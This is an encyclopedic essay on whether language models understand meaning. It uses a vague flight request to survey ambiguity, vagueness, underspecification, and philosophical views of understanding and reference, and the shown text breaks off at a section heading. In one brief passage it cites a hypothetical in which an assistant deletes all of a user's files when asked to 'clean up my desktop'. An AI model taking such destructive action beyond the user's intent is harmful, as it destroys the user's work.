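# Semantic understanding in language models, and whether handling vague requests well shows it

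## Vague, ambiguous and incomplete requests

A language model, the main component of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People write requests to these chatbots in ordinary language, which often leaves out details or has more than one meaning. For example, if someone types "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon," the chatbot might ask whether they mean Tbilisi, the capital of the country, or Atlanta, the capital of the US state. Most people would find that reply sensible, and some would say the program must have understood the request because it picked out the unclear word and named the right alternatives. Others hold that no reply, however apt, could prove that the program understood.

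The disagreement is easier to follow once it is clear what is wrong with the request, and more than one thing is.

### What the request leaves open

"Georgia" is ambiguous because it has two or more distinct meanings or referents (things a word picks out). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives a standard example, "bat", which can mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment. Names can be ambiguous too. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026), a study of how models treat unclear questions, gives the example "Who is Ben Stone?", where several unrelated characters share the name.

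Grammar can also make a whole sentence ambiguous. In "I saw a man with a telescope", either the speaker or the man could have the telescope. In the flight request, "soon" could apply to the flight or to the finding, though hardly anyone would notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that a sentence can be ambiguous even when it is clear what the speaker meant.

"Cheap" poses a different problem because it is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. Huang (2025), in *Who won the last elections?*, a thesis on unclear questions put to language models, borrows an example from the linguist Chris Kennedy. Coffee beans at $1.50 a pound are not expensive by most standards, beans at $20 are, and people find it hard to say whether beans at $9.25 are. Linguists often analyse such words as comparisons with an unstated standard: "x is expensive" is true when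 cost(x) ≥ d, and "x is cheap" when cost(x) ≤ d, where the context supplies the value of d. A $400 fare may be cheap for a flight across an ocean and expensive for a one-hour flight, but some fares will be borderline even when the route is known. "Soon" is similarly vague, since tomorrow is soon and next year is not, but five weeks from now is hard to classify.

Vague words still carry information. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares "tall" with "taller than 173 cm". The longer phrase rules out every height below that figure, while "tall" makes greater heights more probable without ruling any out completely. Likewise, "cheap" directs a fare search towards lower prices without excluding any particular fare.

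The request also omits the departure city and the number of travellers, which anyone would need to carry it out. ("Me" shows whom the search is for, not how many people will fly.) This is underspecification, and no word in the sentence causes it. The encyclopedia entry on ambiguity gives the example of a man with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who says he will visit one of his sisters. The phrase "one of my sisters" has a single clear meaning, but it does not specify which city he will visit.

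A single word can have more than one of these problems. Even if the traveller means the country rather than the state, the airport could be Tbilisi, Kutaisi or Batumi. The state has airports at both Atlanta and Savannah. So a reply that offers "Tbilisi or Atlanta" separates the two meanings of "Georgia" and also fills in a missing detail by assuming the traveller wants the capital.

In everyday speech, people call all of these requests "vague". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that the word has a common sense of "too general", which is separate from having borderline cases. Researchers who test language models also disagree on labels. Su and Cardie class "Who was the president?" as ambiguous, although it lacks a year and none of its words has two relevant meanings. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses "underspecified"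 as the umbrella term for missing information ("what's the capital?"), names that two things share (the Giants, a football team or a baseball team) and words such as "best" that need a standard.

Unclear questions in this broad sense are common. Huang and colleagues used a language model to sort the questions in four standard test sets, and it marked between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in each set as underspecified. Those figures are rough, because the model agreed with expert labels on only 77% of the 150 questions checked.

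The narrower terms are useful because they predict what a helpful reply can look like. Only ambiguity comes with a ready list of readings. "Georgia" usually means one of two places, but the possible standards for "cheap" lie along a continuum, so they can't all be listed. The distinction is not perfectly clean. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats vagueness in words as a form of ambiguity, since "tall" also corresponds to many meanings that are more precise. But neighboring meanings of "tall" differ only slightly ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm"), whereas the meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

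Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in what a speaker can clarify. Someone who says "child" can explain that they meant "offspring" and not "young person", because the word has both senses. They cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that concept is not "on the menu", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness puts it. A chatbot could ask whether "cheap" means under $300 or under $600, but it would have made up those limits, since neither is a sense of the word.

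When a request is underspecified, the list of options has to come from knowledge of the world. "Who played Annie?", another of Su and Cardie's examples, has several answers because there were versions in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Such lists can be short. Su and Cardie sampled 1,000 questions from an existing test set. Of these, 575 were labelled "ambiguous", in Su and Cardie's broad sense, and the test set split them into 2,460 more specific questions, about 4.3 each. There are too many possible departure cities for a short list, unless the chatbot already has information about roughly where the traveller lives.

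### Five ways to reply

Faced with the word "Georgia", a model can do one of five things:

1. Guess silently, and list flights to Atlanta as though there were no other Georgia.
2. Answer while stating its assumption: "Here are flights to Atlanta. Let me know if you meant the country."
3. Cover all the readings, with fares to Atlanta and fares to Tbilisi.
4. Ask an open question, such as "Where exactly would you like to go?"
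5. Offer clarifying choices, that is, give the user two or more specific readings to pick from: "Do you mean Tbilisi or Atlanta?"

In Huang's example of the silent guess, Meta's model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked "When did we become a unified country?" and answered as if "we" meant the United States, which doesn't help a user from another country. That mistake is easy to spot, but a user who knows little about the subject might well miss a subtler one.

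Stating the assumption makes the guess easy to correct. OpenAI recommends something close to this in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a news report on the October 2026 version, describes an example in which a user is comparing job offers. The model may rely on a preference the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

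The new version also advises models to cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible and to seek clarification as needed, as the commentator thezvi summarises it in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Covering both Georgias is easy, but replies become unwieldy as the readings multiply, and "cheap" has no complete set of readings to cover. Huang cites research that links long replies that hedge against every possibility to lower user satisfaction.

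An open question and a set of clarifying choices both leave the decision to the user, but the choices require more from the model. A model could reply "Could you tell me more?" to almost any request, but "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" fits very few. This is why people are more tempted to attribute understanding to a model when it offers clarifying choices than when it gives one of the other replies.

Real replies often mix these options. When Su and Cardie sorted models' replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, they let the categories overlap, because one reply can contain both an answer and a question. A good travel assistant might ask which Georgia the user means, say it is assuming one adult, and sort the fares by price. Sorting handles the vagueness of "cheap" quite well, because the traveller can decide which fares count as cheap.

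The best reply depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. Booking a ticket to the wrong Georgia is worse than listing flights there, because it wastes the fare rather than a minute. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. It advises working out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and asking when appropriate. In practice, what models do depends heavily on their training, and Su and Cardie found that the models they tested rarely asked.

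### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next, written P(next token | tokens so far). To produce text, software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The probabilities come from pre-training, in which developers have the model repeatedly predict the next token across a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the tokens that actually came next would have been more probable. A model fresh from pre-training continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. It might follow the flight request with a travel agent's reply, a second request, or the rest of a forum post, because sentences like this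 one have many different continuations in the text people write.

Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. OpenAI describes training its models on text in the form of conversations, in which the model plays only "the assistant". Developers also use people's ratings of replies to make the kinds of replies people find helpful more probable. After this training, the model tends to respond to a request for a flight. But the software still produces a reply such as "Do you mean Tbilisi or Atlanta?" by picking one token after another using the model's probabilities. Some models write out reasoning before they reply, and that reasoning also consists of predicted tokens.

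### What the sentence means and what the traveller means

Whether a model understood a request involves at least two questions, whether it understood the sentence and whether it understood what the person meant by it, because the two meanings can differ. The distinction owes much to the British philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) explains that he separated what a sentence means in general from what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. For Grice, the speaker's intentions determine what the speaker means. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about someone's abilities, but a person who says it normally wants the door closed, and the listener normally closes it.

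Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, uses the sentence "He is in the grip of a vice" to show how much a listener can understand from knowledge of the language alone. In British spelling, a vice is either a bad habit or a clamp on a workbench. Someone who knows English but nothing about the circumstances can work out that some male person or animal either cannot shake off a bad character trait or has part of his body caught in a tool. To know fully what the speaker said, they would also have to know who "he" is, when the sentence was spoken, and which sense of the phrase the speaker meant.

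Similarly, a reader who knows English and a little geography can work out that the flight request is for a cheap flight to one of two places at an early date, but not which place is meant, who is asking, or what day "soon" is counted from.

Speakers, too, may know some of the missing details but not others. The traveller presumably has one Georgia in mind, and knows the departure city but did not think to type it, so a chatbot can learn both by asking. But the traveller may have no exact figure in mind for "cheap". Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who wrote a dictionary entry on "vague" in 1902, attributed this kind of uncertainty to the speaker's own indeterminate habits of language, not to the listener's ignorance. Unless the traveller has a fixed budget, a chatbot that asks for the highest acceptable fare is asking them to decide on one.

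A reply such as "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" suits a listener who understands the sentence but does not yet know what the speaker means. A human travel agent who asked the question would be in that position, and nobody would doubt that the agent understood English, but it is in doubt whether a language model does.

Companies that build language models use the word "understand" freely. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new Model Spec requires models to understand what users intend, rather than simply follow instructions literally. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not fully follow the document. In a product guideline, "understand" may mean only that replies should fit what people want, but the philosophical dispute usually concerns something more, semantic understanding, which is the grasp of what words and sentences mean. People disagree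 about what that grasp requires. Does a good reply to "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon" show that the model understood the request, and if so, in what sense?

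## What understanding could consist in

The question "Did the model understand the request?" is itself underspecified. It leaves open what counts as the model, which part of the request matters and what understanding is. To fill in these gaps, Chen, Grimm and colleagues suggest in *Machine understanding* (2026) rewriting such questions as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target it may or may not understand. They aim to help people who disagree about a machine work out what they disagree about, and they don't defend a particular account of understanding.

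### The system and the target

S could be language models as a class, one finished model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, a model together with the tools it uses while running, or a model together with the person prompting it. An answer for one of these may be wrong for another. If a travel chatbot searches the web for "Georgia", finds a page listing both the country and the US state, and asks which one the user wants, the model and its search tool have together handled the ambiguity, but the model alone might have missed it. Many products pass requests between several models, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell what they are assessing.

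We also need to specify what is being understood. Given the request "Find me a cheap flight to Georgia soon", someone might understand the word "Georgia", the whole sentence, what this traveller has in mind, or how air travel works. They can understand one of these without the others, as Grice's reader of "He is in the grip of a vice" understands the English without knowing who "he" is.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

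Even when people agree on S and T, they may mean different things by "understand". Chen and colleagues show this with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time.

LOOK-UP is a table recording how far an object was observed to fall in one second, two seconds and so on. Given a time in the table, it returns the recorded distance. EQUATION computes the distance without a table, using d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. For two seconds, the distance is 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres.

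On a test, LOOK-UP, which uses a table of stored measurements, gets 83% of the answers right, while EQUATION, which uses a formula, gets 76%. The formula can do worse than the table because it ignores air resistance, which slows falling objects. The stored measurements already include that effect.

Two imaginary scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because the formula captures something about the process that produced the measurements, which LOOK-UP's table contains only implicitly, if at all.

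Many people will side with Dr Decode because they distrust rote recall. Teachers distinguish understanding from memorisation, and the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that mimics intelligence by looking up its replies. Chen and colleagues think an account of understanding should explain what, if anything, is wrong with a look-up table.

### Understanding as ability

On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. One source is Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning is its use in a language. Later philosophers extended this to understanding, arguing that a person understands "bottle" if they can use the word appropriately in different situations. Wittgenstein denied that understanding a word requires any particular representation in the head.

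Appropriate use is a loose standard. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, offers a stricter one, on which seeing how things connect is the ability to answer "what if things had been different?" questions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen and predict how changing one part will affect the others.

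LOOK-UP fails this kind of test. If its table has rows for two and three seconds and someone asks about 2.5, it has nothing to return. EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 2.5², or about 30.6 metres, which is slightly too far for an object falling through air but close for a stone. Adding a row for 2.5 would fix only that case, because there is always another time between any two rows. EQUATION also answers what-if questions, since it implies that any object would have fallen four times as far if its fall had lasted twice as long. So an ability-based account favours LOOK-UP only if the ability that matters is scoring well on that test. If the ability includes handling new cases, EQUATION understands more.

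Some philosophers doubt that abilities like these set understanding apart from ordinary knowledge. Emily Sullivan argues that knowledge also requires abilities. A driver knows that the traffic light is red only if they would also have got the colour right had it been green.

A bigger difficulty is that observers see only performances and have to infer the ability. If EQUATION predicts falls in a vacuum well, does it understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum? The same doubt applies to a chatbot that asks "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" It may handle ambiguous place names of all kinds, or it may handle "Georgia", a well-known case, but fail on "Córdoba", the name of cities in both Spain and Argentina.

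Further tests can rule out some explanations of a model's success, but they don't settle whether it understands. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis in a puzzling case. The model scores 95% on a benchmark, a standard set of test cases, but it may have relied on shortcuts that fail for this patient. The doctor could check its record on similar cases, but which cases count as similar depends on how the patient's disease works, and the doctor consulted the model because that was unclear.

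### Understanding as internal structure

This is one reason to look inside the system. On an internal-model account, understanding consists in having the right representations or algorithms. (Chen and colleagues call such accounts "model based". The "model" here is something like a mental map of the target, and a language model might not have one.)

Many philosophers treat understanding as a kind of knowledge of what depends on what, an idea that Jaegwon Kim developed. Someone who understands why a metal bar rusted knows that the rust depended on moisture in the air. Philosophers usually take knowledge to involve beliefs, and whether AI systems have beliefs is controversial. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that in machines, a representation with similar content might take the place of a belief.

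EQUATION has such a representation, since its formula gives distance as a function of time. LOOK-UP has only rows of figures that roughly fit the formula. The two systems could give exactly the same answers for times in the table and objects that air hardly slows, but EQUATION would still fare better on an internal-model account.

Applying these accounts to real systems can also lead to different conclusions. Chen and colleagues cite a model that researchers trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained layouts that could not exist. The model had some understanding of how to get around the city on an ability-based account, but this is doubtful on an internal-model account because its map was wrong.

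The main worry about internal-model accounts is that a system could have the right internal structure without using it. If research showed that a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but the person kept misapplying it, most people would hesitate to say that the person understands the law.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, hold that an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information. For example, a model has to track that "keys" is plural to write "are" rather than "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are missing". Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read "singular" or "plural" off the model's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers erase it and check whether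 the model starts getting verbs wrong. Similarly, a model could carry the information that "Georgia" has two referents without using it, and list flights to Atlanta as though there were only one.

For Queloz and Beckmann, a model understands when it has sound internal machinery that is reliably used in the right cases and controls what the model produces. This definition excludes structure that the model has but doesn't use. However, it also requires the structure to produce the right behaviour, which is part of the ability-based view. Chen and colleagues raise the same question about similar definitions. Some philosophers openly accept hybrid accounts that require both internal structure and ability. *Beyond World Models* (2025), by contrast, uses a series of case studies to argue that even a good internal model of the world falls short of human-level understanding.

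### Constituting understanding and being evidence of it

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode interpret the same test score differently, and the difference matters for any argument based on a chatbot's replies. Behaviour constitutes understanding if understanding is simply behaving that way. It is evidence of understanding if understanding consists in something else, which the behaviour makes it more likely that the system has. A body temperature of 39°C constitutes a fever, whereas a flushed face is evidence of one, and fairly weak evidence if the person has just been running.

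On an internal-model account, behaviour can only be evidence of understanding. A single good reply is also only evidence on an ability-based account, because abilities are general. As Chen and colleagues point out, researchers who credit a model with reasoning ability because of its benchmark score do not mean that it can solve only the problems in the benchmark. They treat the score as a sign of a broader ability.

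So the reply "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" is evidence on either account, but of different things. On an ability-based account, it is a sample of the ability itself, and if a model handled ambiguous words well across a wide enough range of cases, there would be nothing further to find out. On an internal-model account, any number of good replies might be very strong evidence, but the question of what produced them would remain open.

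How strongly good answers indicate understanding depends on what else could have produced them. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who score well usually have the knowledge and skills the exam samples. GPT-4 scored in the top 10%, but Chen and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind the exam may not hold for a machine. The model may generalise less well than a student with the same score.

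Millière and Buckner describe performance as "defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning that further information can undercut it. If a model passes a test and then fails trivial variations of it, the pass is weaker evidence. Failure is likewise defeasible evidence that a system lacks a competence, since the system may have it and fail because of some unrelated feature of the test.

### Whether history matters

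Some people would add a condition about how the system acquired its abilities or internal structure. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Anyone who says that the system understands only the first Alex thinks that history matters, because nothing about its present state or abilities distinguishes between the two.

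Philosophers have a similar debate about people. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads a history of the Comanche that is full of errors, and whose dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig thinks this reader could come to understand the subject, even though they learned the truth by luck. Critics such as Duncan Pritchard reply that a person has to get their understanding from a reliable source.

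If understanding something requires a history that connects to it, LOOK-UP has a stronger claim to understanding. If its entries are real measurements, it has a direct connection to real falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. It might then count as understanding something narrow, such as those particular falls, though hardly gravity. Chen and colleagues don't specify EQUATION's history, but its success suggests that real measurements shaped it somehow. The requirement may matter more for words, since on some theories a name like "Georgia" refers to a place because of a chain of past uses.

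### More and less understanding

Understanding can be deeper or shallower, and what counts as deeper depends on the account. On an internal-model account, a system understands more deeply if its model contains principles that are more fundamental. Newton's laws are more fundamental than Kepler's laws of planetary motion, for example, because physicists can derive Kepler's laws from Newton's. On an ability-based account, a system understands more deeply if it succeeds more reliably or across a wider range of tasks.

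*Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper about what it is to understand a whole subject, grades people on how well they can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified they are in accepting it. Similar measures apply to machines and can rank them differently. LOOK-UP fits the recorded facts better, but EQUATION is more useful in new cases, so there may be no single ranking of the two.

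"Understands" is a vague word, like "cheap", and whether a model counts as understanding something depends on where the speaker sets the threshold. A model might know that Georgia is both a country and a US state, and that each has an airport, but make mistakes about which airlines fly to each or whether a traveller needs a visa. A customer who wants a ticket may say the model understands the request, while an examiner testing knowledge of travel would want more. Two people can disagree about whether the model understands just because they have different thresholds, and more evidence about the model won't settle that disagreement.

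### Whether understanding needs consciousness

Understanding seems harder to treat as a matter of degree if it requires subjective experience, at least if a system has either some experience or none. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet had the experiences needed to understand the word, not that her vocabulary is lacking.

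Such experiences are different from the feeling of having understood something, which is a poor guide to whether one has understood it. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often feel they know how a helicopter gets off the ground and turn out to be badly wrong.

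Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, argues that experience has a deeper role in understanding. Bourget learned at school that the Sun has about 1,300,000 times the volume of the Earth and readily believed it, but grasped it better after picturing a basketball next to an apple seed. On a rival theory, grasping a fact means being able to draw the right conclusions from it. That theory could apply to machines, which can draw conclusions whether or not they experience anything.

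Bourget objects that the inferential theory has no workable measure of how much someone grasps. Every proposition has infinitely many consequences, and a brain can draw only finitely many. If grasp is measured by the share of consequences a person can draw, everyone's share is zero and nobody grasps anything. If it is measured by the conclusions a perfectly rational thinker would draw, everyone grasps everything they can think. A defender could count only the conclusions that matter, as teachers do when they set an exam, but would then have to say which conclusions matter.

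Bourget also argues that someone can draw all the right conclusions from a fact and still not grasp it. The Sun's volume is about 1.412 × 10¹⁸ cubic kilometres. Bourget can infer that the Sun is bigger than a house and would make a bad tennis ball, but the thought would have felt the same to Bourget if the exponent had been 19. A person who has never seen colours could learn enough to draw more conclusions about them than most sighted people do, and still not fully grasp that ripe tomatoes are red. McSweeney, in *Why Mary left her room* (2023), endorses Bourget's arguments that grasping is a matter of experience, not inference.

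The colour case is persuasive, but how far it extends is less clear. Many people who book flights to Tbilisi have never seen the city, even in a picture, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the word "Tbilisi".

*Can There Be Meaning Without Conscious Experience?* (Masi, 2026) extends the dispute to language models. Masi accepts that human feedback, other kinds of data and even a robot body may make a system better at using words correctly, but argues that none of these explains why a symbol should mean anything to the system itself. Masi tentatively concludes that this kind of meaning "plausibly requires phenomenal consciousness", that is, subjective experience.

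In *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026), Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi distinguish structural meaning, which lies in the relations among concepts, from the conscious experience of meaning. They argue that language models have learned enough of the structure to understand language without experiencing anything. They compare this to dancing, which a person can do skilfully while barely aware of the steps. In their view, John Searle fails to separate competence with meaning from awareness of it in his Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following rules.

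They also use mathematics to argue that meaning can go beyond anyone's experience. Once mathematicians had defined a group, a kind of algebraic structure, the definition had consequences that nobody had yet thought of. This example may show that meanings can exist without anyone experiencing them, but it doesn't show that a system with no experiences can understand them, which their argument requires.

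The disagreement is clearest in the case of Mary, an imaginary scientist devised by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she steps outside and sees something red, Bourget would say that she grasps for the first time what she already knew. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that she understood it all along and has gained a new way of accessing it. Both sides agree on what happens to her, so no further fact about colour vision would settle the disagreement.

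Experience might also matter only as a cause of understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that feeling love may be the only way to form an adequate internal model of love, and that the model, once formed, would be the understanding. The dispute would then be partly about whether a system with no feelings could learn the same model from what people have written.

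## What grasping a meaning requires

Someone who has only read about Georgia can still know that Tbilisi is its capital and conclude that a flight to Tbilisi is a flight to Georgia. Inferential semantics treats meaning as relations like these between an expression and other expressions, including what follows from it. Referential semantics treats meaning as the connection between an expression and something in the world, such as between the word "Georgia" and the country in the Caucasus.

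People can reason with a name without referring to anything real, and vice versa. A reader of a fantasy novel may learn the capital, borders and climate of an invented country and draw sound conclusions about it, though its name refers to no real place. Someone who overhears the word "Georgia" on a train and asks "What's Georgia?" is asking about a real place while knowing almost nothing about it.

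Relations between words could be enough for a model to answer a question about Georgia with "Tbilisi or Atlanta?" In text, "Georgia" sometimes appears near "Tbilisi" and "Caucasus" and sometimes near "Atlanta" and "Savannah". A system that had sorted these two uses could name both alternatives even if none of its words were connected to a place. So people who agree that a model asked the right question may still disagree about whether it grasped what the word means.

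### Six positions

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the literature by which kind of semantics writers attribute to models and where they think reference comes from. Of 16 possible combinations, Søgaard finds that people have argued for five, and adds a sixth:

1. Models have no semantics. They have learned which word forms follow which, and nothing about meaning. Søgaard places John Searle here, along with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith.
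2. Models have inferential semantics only. William Rapaport, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy hold this view.
3. Models have both kinds, and their words refer because the models' internal structure mirrors the structure of the world. Ellie Pavlick and Holger Lyre argue for this, as Søgaard did in earlier work.
4. Models have both kinds, and their words refer because chains of communication link them to the things people named. This is the view of Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, and Steffen Koch.
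5. All models have inferential semantics, but only chatbots that have learned from human feedback have referential semantics. Søgaard attributes this to Patrick Butlin, and to Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière.
6. Models and chatbots have both kinds, and reference comes from internal structure as well as from outside causes. This is Søgaard's current view. Internal structure may fix what colour words refer to, while chains of communication are a more natural explanation for names.

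In a 2022 survey of language technology researchers, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Søgaard suspects that the first two camps mostly agree. Models do well on tests of inference and synonymy, and they are too small to have memorised all their training text. Someone who says that models have no semantics may therefore mean only that the models' words don't refer to anything.

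### The octopus and the dictionary

The best-known argument that models cannot learn meaning is a thought experiment that Bender and Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the things the words are about. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that a system exposed only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

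Along with their claim about meaning, Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail if an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult. That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and that a superintelligent octopus should do even better. In their retelling, the islanders may never notice the switch. Even so, they say, the octopus's signals intuitively mean nothing in themselves, and "coconut" has a meaning only for the islanders who read it.

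In this form, the argument is a version of what is known as the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols could become connected to something outside the symbol system. Stevan Harnad, who described the problem in 1990, asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from just a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry would lead only to more Chinese characters. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of dictionary entries, but if those numbers only record how words are used with other words, the model seems to have the same problem.

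One reply is that many current models are less isolated than the octopus. Some take in images and sound, and some act. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent that deletes a file and then can no longer open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the word "delete". They think this weakens the octopus argument, but note that the feedback reaches the model mostly as more text and has a lasting effect only if developers use it for further training.

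Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that senses are what language models need to grasp meaning. They imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and engineers train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. This network would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, it would still be predicting records of other people's interactions with the world. Linking words to images connects representations within the system to each other, but doesn't explain what connects any of them to actual footballs.

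They also distinguish reference from conversational grounding, the work speakers do together to establish that they have understood each other. Asking a traveller "Do you mean Tbilisi or Atlanta?" is an example. The question can settle which place the traveller has in mind, but only if at least the traveller already connects the names to places.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning requires a connection to things. Millière and Buckner explain that Piantadosi and Hill point to terms such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful but have no clear referents. On their view, a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. People use those concepts when they write, so text provides rich evidence about these roles, and a model could learn them without encountering the world.

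These examples show that some words can have meaning without referents, but not that "Georgia" can. A traveller who buys a ticket to Georgia needs the word to refer to a real place. The most serious objection is that a web of relations does not determine what it is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that indefinitely many webs could be coherent, and ask what makes one of them fit our world. A novelist could in principle invent a planet that matched the Earth fact for fact. Every word would have the same role in the novel as in an atlas, but only the atlas would be about real places. Piantadosi and Hill could accept this and say that grasping a meaning requires only the web. Then the dispute would be partly over whether to count reference as part of meaning.

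Their view has other difficulties, which Millière and Buckner describe. If a word's meaning depends on the whole web, a change to any part could change every meaning in it. Ned Block's original version of the theory also included links to perception and action, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward sense.

People who hold that internal structure mirrors the world try to derive reference from the relations among words alone. Søgaard's main argument concerns translation. Software can line up the word vectors of two languages and extract a bilingual dictionary, without any translations to learn from. This works because the words are arranged in similar ways in both languages, and Søgaard attributes the similarity to the world that both describe. Philosophers have objected since the 1920s that similarity of structure shows little, because it is easy to find some mapping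 between almost any two sets of things. Søgaard replies that the mapping is not arbitrary here, since the measure of distance between vectors is fixed in advance.

But the vectors line up with another language, or with the vectors of a system that processes images. Søgaard calls this "weak" referential semantics, a connection to some representation of the world, as opposed to a "strong" connection to the world itself. Søgaard claims evidence only for the weak kind, which might not count as an escape for Harnad's dictionary reader.

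### Inherited reference

A model's words may be connected to the world before the model processes them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that the history of the text models learn from may be enough to make their words refer. They draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. In Saul Kripke's version, which Cappelen and Dever set out in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), someone gives a thing its name in a kind of baptism, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker.

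In their main example, slightly adapted, a student called Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and later repeats this to her teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved it. Yet she has plainly said something false about Peano, which she could not have done unless the name referred to him when she used it. Getting the name from people who used it for Peano was enough for her to refer to him.

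Models also get their words from people who used them to refer to things. When "Georgia" appears in training text, someone was usually writing about the country or the state. On this view, the octopus argument rests on the false assumption that the messages are only shapes.

The main objection comes from Kripke's own theory, which requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to their pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. It is doubtful that a model can have such an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, little more than an intention to belong to a community of speakers, and that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have it.

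Others try to do without the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch thinks a model's design can replace it, because engineers build models to continue the patterns of past use. Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough to pass on a name. These proposals work best for existing names. Lederman and Mahowald point out that models can also introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have just made out of typed characters, and a new name has no earlier use to draw on. They suggest crediting models with intentions where doing so best explains what the models do.

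Søgaard objects that inheritance is too easy. A model that learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal connection to its training text as the best chatbot. Or suppose two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because it has linked doors with slamming and the other because it has linked them with Benny. The first seems to understand more, but both have the same causal connection to the sentence.

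Lucy refers to Peano but understands very little about him, which counts against equating understanding with being linked to the right chain. It is a weaker objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, whose paper is about whether models' words refer.

### Grounding through feedback

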